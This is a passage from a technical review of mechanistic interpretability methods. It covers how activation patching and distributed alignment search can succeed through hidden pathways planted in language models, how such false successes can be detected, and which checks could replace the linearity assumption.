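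An intervention's effect can depend on context even when the model has no hidden pathway. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching score for one component also includes its interactions with other components, which can hide or inflate its importance. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the signals outside a proposed circuit can make the worse of two circuits score higher. Restoring some of the original signals reversed this ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

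### Training DAS to stay near ordinary activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second objective to DAS, the counterfactual-latent loss. Grant had introduced it in *Model Alignment Search* (2025) for comparing two networks when researchers can intervene on only one of them. For each patch, they average ordinary activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce. The loss then penalises the patched activation ĥ for differing from this average, h*:

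½·|ĥ − h*|² − ½·cos(ĥ, h*)

When they gave this loss a small weight in the 7-billion-parameter model, DAS kept its accuracy and its patched activations moved closer to ordinary ones. They also simulated a layer with ten classes and trained DAS either on the network's answers or on a version of this loss restricted to the relevant subspaces. The restricted loss reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with both. In a related test over 30 training runs, maps with less divergence tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on (R² = 0.73).

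In the small network, the loss has the same weakness as the projection. If class is the only variable, h* for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network answers B at that point. The loss also discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they left open how to tell the two kinds of divergence apart.

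### Pathways that no test prompt activates

In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the right reason, so Liu and Chen planted pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen patched in an activation from a prompt that differed only in number or gender, either at the subject or at the last token, and counted the patch as a success if the model switched to the other answer.

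Each pathway starts with a direction u in the input x to a later feed-forward block. A planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. If the largest value is 4 and b is 4.5, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt, but a patch that raises u·x to 6 makes it output 1.5. Each modified model had 24 such units. Half of them used directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot, and half used directions along which they hardly vary. The units affected the answer in one of four ways:

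| Family | Effect of the planted units | Does each existing neuron stay in its ordinary range? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units change the scores of words directly | Yes, but the new units become active |
| Hijack | They drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer | No |
| Distributed | They drive 64 existing neurons | No |
| In-range | They drive 128 existing neurons, with a cap on each | Yes |

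Checking units one at a time can reveal silent, hijack and distributed pathways, because at least one unit takes a value it never takes on the test prompts. With an in-range pathway, only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran every intervention twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. If the intended answer leads by 3 points with them on but trails by 1 with them off, the patch is a wrong-mechanism success. If the answer still leads by 1 with them off, the patch is "pathway-dominated", because the pathways supplied more than half of the 3-point lead.

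These labels are exact, but they don't show how often hidden pathways arise in ordinary training. The planted units were strong, and many of the interventions deliberately overshot, with some mean-difference patches at up to five times the usual strength. The pathways are also known to be inactive only on the test prompts, and other text might activate them.

### Two ways to detect the wrong mechanism

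An obvious way to look for patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the patched activation is from ordinary ones. Liu and Chen tried several measures, including the distance to the nearest ordinary activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through its 30 nearest neighbours. Grant and colleagues also use the second measure.

Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the later layers and can be used without knowing the planted pathways. For each neuron in the later feed-forward blocks, they record the range of its activations on ordinary prompts with the same answer, excluding the top and bottom 0.1%. They then repeat the patched run and clamp every neuron to its range, one layer after another. HPC is the resulting drop in the answer's lead, divided by the typical lead on ordinary prompts. If clamping reduces a lead of 3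 to 0.5 and the typical lead is 2.5, HPC is 1.

A variant for in-range pathways first moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted through its nearest ordinary neighbours, then clamps it. The table gives the AUROC for successful interventions only. AUROC is the probability that a measure scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. "Distance" is the distance to the fitted surface at the patched layer, and ranges cover the three visible families.

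| Model and task | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verb number | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verb number | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
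| Pythia-6.9B, verb number | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verb number | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

In most rows, distance from ordinary activations did worse than chance at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, which were usually closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. When they included failed interventions, distance identified pathway-dominated cases somewhat better than chance, but a researcher who draws conclusions from successful patches needs to tell genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones.

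Distance also can't separate harmless from pernicious divergence. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. The distance measures then flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, while HPC flagged none.

Grant and colleagues proposed a more causal test. It adds the off-distribution part of a patched activation to other ordinary activations and checks whether the output changes. The test flagged only 4% of the harmless cases in the synthetic network, but its AUROC in the language models ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

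Some tools use distance from ordinary activations to judge patches. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score outputs during training, flags a patched activation if it is more than 2 units from the ordinary average, after adjusting for how much activations vary in each direction. It calls a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score, and harmless otherwise. A patch that works through a hidden pathway but stays close to ordinary activations would not be flagged, while a genuine patch with a large effect could be called pernicious. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a model of ordinary activations that can move a steered activation back among them. Liu and Chen note that this method also considers only the patched layer.

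Clamping scores high on visible pathways partly because of how the label is defined. A silent unit's ordinary range is exactly zero, so clamping switches the unit off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the label. Some scores also depend on few cases. On verb number, GPT-2 had only 14 to 27 wrong-mechanism successes per visible family. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many experiments where they can.

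No method reliably detected in-range pathways, which are the more informative test. Projection helped on both tasks in the Pythia models and on verb number in Qwen, but every measure was close to chance or worse on gender in Qwen.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the modified models, where it could reach the intended answer through the model's own mechanism or through a planted pathway. In a restricted version, they barred DAS from using the 32 directions along which the activations varied most and the direction it had learned on the unmodified model. The table gives the percentage of successes that were pathway-dominated across the three visible families.

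| Model | DAS, gender | DAS, verb number | Restricted DAS, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | about 100% |

With silent pathways in GPT-2, for example, DAS changed the gender answer 91% of the time, but 90% of these successes were pathway-dominated. A 91% success rate would normally count as good evidence that DAS had found the model's gender feature. On verb number, where the natural signal was strong, GPT-2's own mechanism was apparently easier to use. DAS also relied much less on in-range pathways, which dominated 6% to 25% of its successes on gender.

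The GPT-2 illusion discussed earlier involved a similar shortcut, but here the researchers knew where it was. These percentages show that gradient descent will use a hidden pathway if it is easier than the model's own. They depend on the strength of the planted pathways, so they don't estimate how often DAS is wrong in unmodified models. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 8% to 26% of gender examples, but nearly all of these successes were false in three of the four models. A researcher might have mistaken them for evidence of a second gender feature.

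Liu and Chen then added a penalty to DAS that increases as activations in the later feed-forward blocks move away from a flat subspace fitted to ordinary activations for the intended answer. They tested it at an early layer of GPT-2. On gender, the penalty reduced the share of successes dominated by the pathway from at least 98.5% to less than 5% for the visible families. DAS still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% without the penalty, so the model's own mechanism had already been available.

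With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, but 92% to 100% of its remaining successes on gender were still pathway-dominated. Excluding the genuine directions had left few alternatives to the pathway.

This penalty acts on later layers, while the counterfactual-latent loss acts on the patched activation. Liu and Chen did not test that loss on their pathways. It may not be enough, because their distance results show that many patched activations that succeed through the wrong mechanism are already close to ordinary activations.

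### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen next applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways. They looked for successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that values outside the ordinary range supply more than a typical lead. With whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, no more than 0.8% of successes met this criterion in every model and task.

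Restricted DAS gave similar results in most models. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when only one principal component and the original DAS direction were excluded. None of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The model's genuine signal probably extends over more directions than the two excluded, as Wu and colleagues argued in their reply about the GPT-2 illusion.

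Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on verb number and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1, and some reached about 6. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where whole-activation patches produced none. Clamping only the usually inactive neurons did not reveal these cases, so the patches must have driven normally active neurons beyond their ordinary range.

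Liu and Chen describe these successes as candidates because they have no switch to turn a suspected pathway off. The clamping itself may affect later layers, which would make HPC too high. The ordinary ranges also come from prompts built on the same few templates, so a value outside those ranges might be normal in other text.

Interpreting the low rates in the other models requires knowing what the test can miss. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The results for unmodified models are therefore evidence against strong pathways that push single neurons out of range, but hardly any evidence against pathways made of unusual combinations.

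HPC also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found signs of such pathways in six unmodified models with up to a billion parameters. They tested 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence, and in 4,300 of them DAS had an effect but patching the whole activation did not. This count excludes places where patching the whole activation had a significant positive effect in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects in the 4,300 cases were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. When they held the attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the summed effect fell by 75%.

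Patching along a learned direction can produce such an effect by making the last token attend more to the patched token than it would if the whole activation were patched. In one film review, patching the whole activation of a verb at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had about a tenth of the effect of changing the input. Patching along the direction learned by DAS had 86% of the effect of changing the input, but only 9% with attention held fixed. The change DAS makes to the activation is never larger than the difference between the source and base activations, so the problem can't be detected from the size of the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't know whether any ordinary input activates these attention pathways or only interventions do.

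## Checks that could replace the linearity assumption

Limiting alignment maps to rotations makes it harder for the maps to compute the task's answers themselves, but it also rules out features such as the onion code. Researchers who drop the limit need another way to exclude maps that compute the answers. Several checks could partly do this, and most are also worth running on linear maps, which can find spurious features too.

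### Stating the claim in advance

Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers in 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", often about different layers and features. Even one word can cover several features. One study of "gender" turned "king" into "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues therefore propose replacing the general hypothesis with a claim about one case. The researcher names the model, the layer, the dataset D, a rule that gives each input x its correct label y(x), a loss, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

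average over D of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate claim, for which the researcher also has to name an intervention and predict its effect on the output.

Only the expression W·h(x) + b makes this a claim about linearity. A researcher could replace it with a circle or the onion formula, as long as they choose it before the experiment. Choosing in advance prevents people from redefining the feature after a failure, or from trying layers until one works. Searching over 32 layers, three token positions and five subspace sizes means 480 attempts. If each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass.

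A precise claim about linearity can still be uninformative. With 4,096 neurons and 4,000 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, so the researcher has to measure its loss on new examples. Statistical tests don't remove the problem. Lee and colleagues point out that such a test may only reject the hypothesis that activations are normally distributed, which is little evidence about whether features are linear.

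### Accuracy against map complexity

A researcher can train a series of maps, from single neurons through rotations to reversible networks of increasing depth, for both the trained network and a copy with random weights. The researcher then plots interchange-intervention accuracy on new inputs against the complexity of the map. If simple maps succeed only on the trained network, training has probably made the variable easier to reach. If both curves rise together, the accuracy probably comes from the map rather than from what the network learned. In the Pythia experiments by Sutter and colleagues, only the simpler maps distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

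The plot depends on how the researcher orders the maps. In the small recurrent networks, the onion edit had about as many learned parameters as a rotation, but it worked where linear patches and even a general nonlinear probe failed. A researcher whose series left out the onion formula might have seen a flat line near zero and concluded that the network did not store the sequence. Training can also fail, so each point on the plot needs several runs.

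### Random labels and description length

A control task keeps the inputs and the probe but replaces the labels with ones the model has no reason to encode. For example, the researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its accuracy could come from memorising words.

Random labels follow no rule, so they can't expose a map that learns a rule of its own, such as how to compare two lists of numbers. A better control for interventions is a false algorithm whose rule is as simple as the proposed one's. The version of the carry that adds 7 instead of 10 was such a control, and Sutter and colleagues learned more about the original result from it than they would have from another test set.

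Description length measures how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations takes 1,000 bits without a probe, if both labels are equally common. With a probe, the sender transmits the labels in batches and retrains the probe after each batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.152 bits at p = 0.9. If the first 100 labels take 1 bit each and the rest take 0.152, the total is about 237 bits. A probe that has to memorise each word saves little, because every new word needs a full bit.

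One could score an alignment map the same way, using the outputs that the algorithm predicts after each patch as the labels. A short description would still be ambiguous if the map could quickly learn the task from the inputs, so this check also needs an untrained network for comparison.

### New inputs and new tasks

Maps that had solved the name task for an untrained model failed on test sentences with unfamiliar names. The benchmark *MIB* has a similar safeguard, a private test set for this task with names and objects that appear in none of the public data.

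Inputs that can distinguish between two explanations are more useful than additional inputs like those already tested. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* describes an attention head in Maia-3, a chess transformer. Causal evidence had suggested that the head detects forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Tests designed to challenge this explanation showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

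Testing an edit on a new task is stricter than testing it on a new input. If an edit found with "Two days from Monday is" really changes the day the model represents, it should also change the answer to "The day before Monday is". If it does, the result would be hard to explain by saying that the map had learned to add days. Failure is less informative, because the model may represent the day separately for different tasks.

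### Placebo directions

Researchers often compare a direction's effect with the effects of random directions. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses, so the tested direction can easily have a larger effect even if it overlaps only slightly with one that matters. A stricter test uses a placebo direction, which represents a different but related concept. The researcher applies it at the same layer and with the same step length.

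*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* applied such a check to a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that chooses moves without searching ahead. It studied the absolute pin, in which a piece cannot legally move because it shields its king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen. A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines: a plain encoding of the board, an untrained copy of the model, and random labels. Patching along the difference between the average activations with and without a pin also changed the model's estimate of the position's value. By the usual standards, this is good evidence for a pin feature.

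The placebo was the direction for a broader concept, a king and a long-range piece on the same line. It was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction but had a larger effect at the same step length. In a second control, the model's recommended move rarely changed, although the patches often pushed the value estimate into a different bucket (one of the ranges into which the model sorts its estimates). The probe and the patch worked best at different layers, both in this model and in a version with 9 million parameters.

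These controls show that the change in value is not specific to pins. Every pin involves such a line, so the model may still use both concepts. A more specific prediction would be that writing in a pin lowers the scores of moves by the shielding piece and leaves most other moves' scores unchanged.

The result depends on the choice of placebos, so researchers should choose them before they see any effects. An unrelated concept may be as easy to outperform as a random direction, while a closely related concept may outperform a genuine feature because the model uses that concept more.

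### Networks with a known algorithm

All of these checks are indirect, because nobody knows which algorithm an ordinary language model uses. Researchers can instead test methods on networks built to use a particular algorithm. The tool Tracr compiles a program into transformer weights, but the resulting networks are much sparser than trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to match such programs. Their training rewards a network when patching an assigned component has the effect that the program predicts, and prevents unassigned components from affecting the output.

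*MIB* includes a network of this kind for the name task. Each method ranks the connections between components, and its score is how often a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. A random ranking scored 0.44, and the best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection separately scored only 0.28, although most of the other methods are designed to approximate it. On GPT-2, the same method had produced the circuits whose behaviour was closest to the full model's, so matching a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right circuit. However, the low score may simply be due to *MIB* using fewer examples for this slow method.

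The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods find variables in ordinary language models, where the true answer is unknown. The table gives the interchange-intervention accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with results from *MIB* and the later competition that Arad and colleagues describe.

| Variable | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a nonlinear network |
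|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 80% | 72% | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| A city's language | 64% | 57% | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 73% | 65% | 91% | not tested | 94% |

Adding tanh improved accuracy on both city attributes, but the much more flexible network gave no further improvement. This might suggest that the flexible map isn't simply solving the task, since it would then be likely to score higher. However, the ranking only shows which method best controls the output. It can't show which one finds the variable that the model uses, because the accuracy in the table is also what DAS trains to increase, and neither source reports the same comparison on an untrained model.

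In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used known algorithms to calibrate a test of whether two networks work in the same way. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. Four sort the numbers and two count them. The test compares the activations of two networks and of variants made by changing parts that don't matter to the task. Its average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

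The test does not require a description of the algorithm, but it measures how well a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Two recurrent networks that repeat a sequence in the same way could therefore appear to run different algorithms if one uses a linear code and the other an onion code.

Training each variable into an assigned component also favours methods that look for variables in components or simple directions. Researchers could build a fairer test by inserting an invertible nonlinear function after one layer of a known network and its inverse before the next. The outputs would stay the same, and the researchers would know the exact nonlinear code. Liu and Chen's planted pathways provide the opposite case, in which researchers know that a successful patch is false.

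### Restrictions other than linearity

Several papers from autumn 2026 suggest other limits on what counts as a feature. Yao and colleagues want every claim about a representation to specify which changes of coordinates should not affect the claim. These must include any change the architecture allows that leaves the output the same.

An attention head compares tokens by taking dot products of a query vector with several key vectors. Suppose the query is (1, 2) and two keys are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The dot products are 5 and 7. Doubling the first number in every query and halving it in every key leaves both products unchanged, but raises the cosine similarity between the two keys from 0.60 to 0.68. The similarity between keys can therefore change while the head's computation stays the same, yet published analyses rely on it. Similarly, an invertible linear change may turn a circle into an ellipse,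 but any feature that forms a closed loop in a plane will still form one afterward.

This requirement doesn't assume linearity, but it also doesn't identify features or separate genuine features from spurious ones. Yao and colleagues support it with an audit of published methods and don't test it on language models.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* considers features that occupy a block of several coordinates. It proves that applying any invertible function to each block, even a nonlinear one, and rearranging the coordinates doesn't change the meaning of interventions on whole blocks. Mixing blocks can change that meaning. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are binary variables and we replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match. Setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to the current value of x₂, so an edit that involved only one variable now depends on another.

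On this view, a map may transform a feature's coordinates nonlinearly but may not combine them with another feature's. The theorem assumes that someone has already found the blocks and a correct algorithm, which is the hard part. In experiments on small autoencoders trained on artificial data, edits transferred accurately between models. Six of ten additional models were discarded for poor reconstruction, and no language models were tested.

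In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) keep the linearity assumption but try to make it testable. They assume that every activation is a sum of fixed directions, or atoms, of which at most K are active at once. If the inputs include enough combinations of atoms, this description is unique in the strong sense that any exact description with fewer atoms must use at least 2K of them on some input. They also prove that larger sparse autoencoders should recover more of the most common atoms, so features found by a small autoencoder should reappear in larger ones.

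One test compared the directions that different autoencoders found in two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched when the autoencoders had different training data, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

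A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Suppose a small autoencoder covers a circle with four directions and a larger one covers it with eight. Each of the four will have a match within 22.5 degrees, even though the circle contains no atoms. Matching features by when they are active is a stricter test, and 60% to 66% of features passed it. Peng and colleagues argue that curves are compatible with atoms, so the results support stable features but don't rule out curved ones. They did no interventions and leave the residual streams of language models for later work.

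Researchers can also change the model to fit the restriction. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained an autoencoder with a penalty that kept its directions almost perpendicular, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. In one math problem, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. They report that the penalty made edits more isolated without reducing accuracy on math problems. This shows that a real language model can work with such features after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the original model used them.

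### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Another option is to decompose the network's weights into a sum of matrices, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Each matrix usually has the form u·vᵀ, which reads the activation along v and writes the result along u.

Inspecting the weights could expose some spurious patches. In the earlier example with two neurons, a and b, the weights show that no later layer reads a and that no earlier layer writes the input's property to b, whatever effect a patch along their diagonal has.

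*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies adversarial parameter decomposition to a language model. It finds that the parts of attention layers have specific roles and typically span several heads, which suggests that heads are not always the right units. It also traces circuits, including one for closing brackets, and changes the model's algorithm by editing its parameters by hand.

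The choice of map doesn't disappear, however. A layer that copies two neurons has the weights

(1, 0)·(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)·(0, 1)ᵀ

but one can write exactly the same matrix with the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first version copies each neuron, and the second copies their sum and difference. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, address this by requiring each part of the weights to read or write features found in the activations. They demonstrate the method on Qwen-3-8B. That makes the answer less arbitrary, but it also brings back any mistakes in the activation features. Each block still reads and writes along straight lines, so a nonlinear feature would have to appear in the way several blocks interact.

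### A protocol for one curved feature

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model places the hour of the day on a closed curve and uses it to answer questions such as "It is 15:00. What time will it be in five hours?" The proposed curve is

γ(t) = c + Σₖ [aₖ·cos(2πkt/24) + bₖ·sin(2πkt/24)], for k = 1, 2, 3

where t is the hour and c, aₖ and bₖ are vectors to be fitted. One way to test the claim would be as follows:

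1. Fix the model, the layer, the token, the wording of the prompts and the form of the curve. Also fix a threshold, such as 80% success on new prompts and a lead of 30 percentage points over every control.
2. Fit the curve to 16 hours, leaving out every third one, and check that edits to the missing hours work. Refit it with the hours shuffled, which should make the edits fail.
3. Change hour t to hour u by adding γ(u) − γ(t). Compare this with steering along a line, patching the six-dimensional subspace that contains the curve's shape, and using a reversible network. Use source prompts that name a different weekday, and repeat everything on an untrained copy.
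4. Apply two placebos of the same length: a random step within the subspace, and a step along a curve fitted to ordinary numbers, as in "15 eggs".
5. Test points between the hours. Neighbouring hours are a poor choice for comparing curved and straight paths, because on a circle the middle of the straight line would be less than 1% closer to the centre than the arc. For hours six apart, it would be 29% closer. Check separately whether "15:30" puts the activation between 15:00 and 16:00, and whether writing that point in has the same effect as the phrase.
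6. Without refitting the curve, ask whether it is morning and which weekday it is. The first answer should follow the edit, and the second should not change.
7. Repeat the successful edits with later neurons clamped to their ordinary ranges, and map where ordinary activations lie among the regions that produce each answer.
8. Run the same procedure on a network built to store the hours as 24 unrelated directions. If it reports a curve there too, the procedure is too permissive.

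The conclusion depends on which edits succeed:

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The line works as well as the curve | One direction is enough to control this task |
| The curve and the six-dimensional patch both work, and neither changes the weekday | The hour has a flat subspace, and the curve describes how its values are arranged there |
| The curve works, but the six-dimensional patch also changes the weekday | The two features may share the subspace, which would contradict linearity even in the wider sense |
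| Edits work at the 24 hours but not between them | The model may use 24 separate points |
| The curve for ordinary numbers works equally well | The edit may change a number, not a time |
| Only the reversible network works, and it also works on the untrained copy | The map is probably solving the task |
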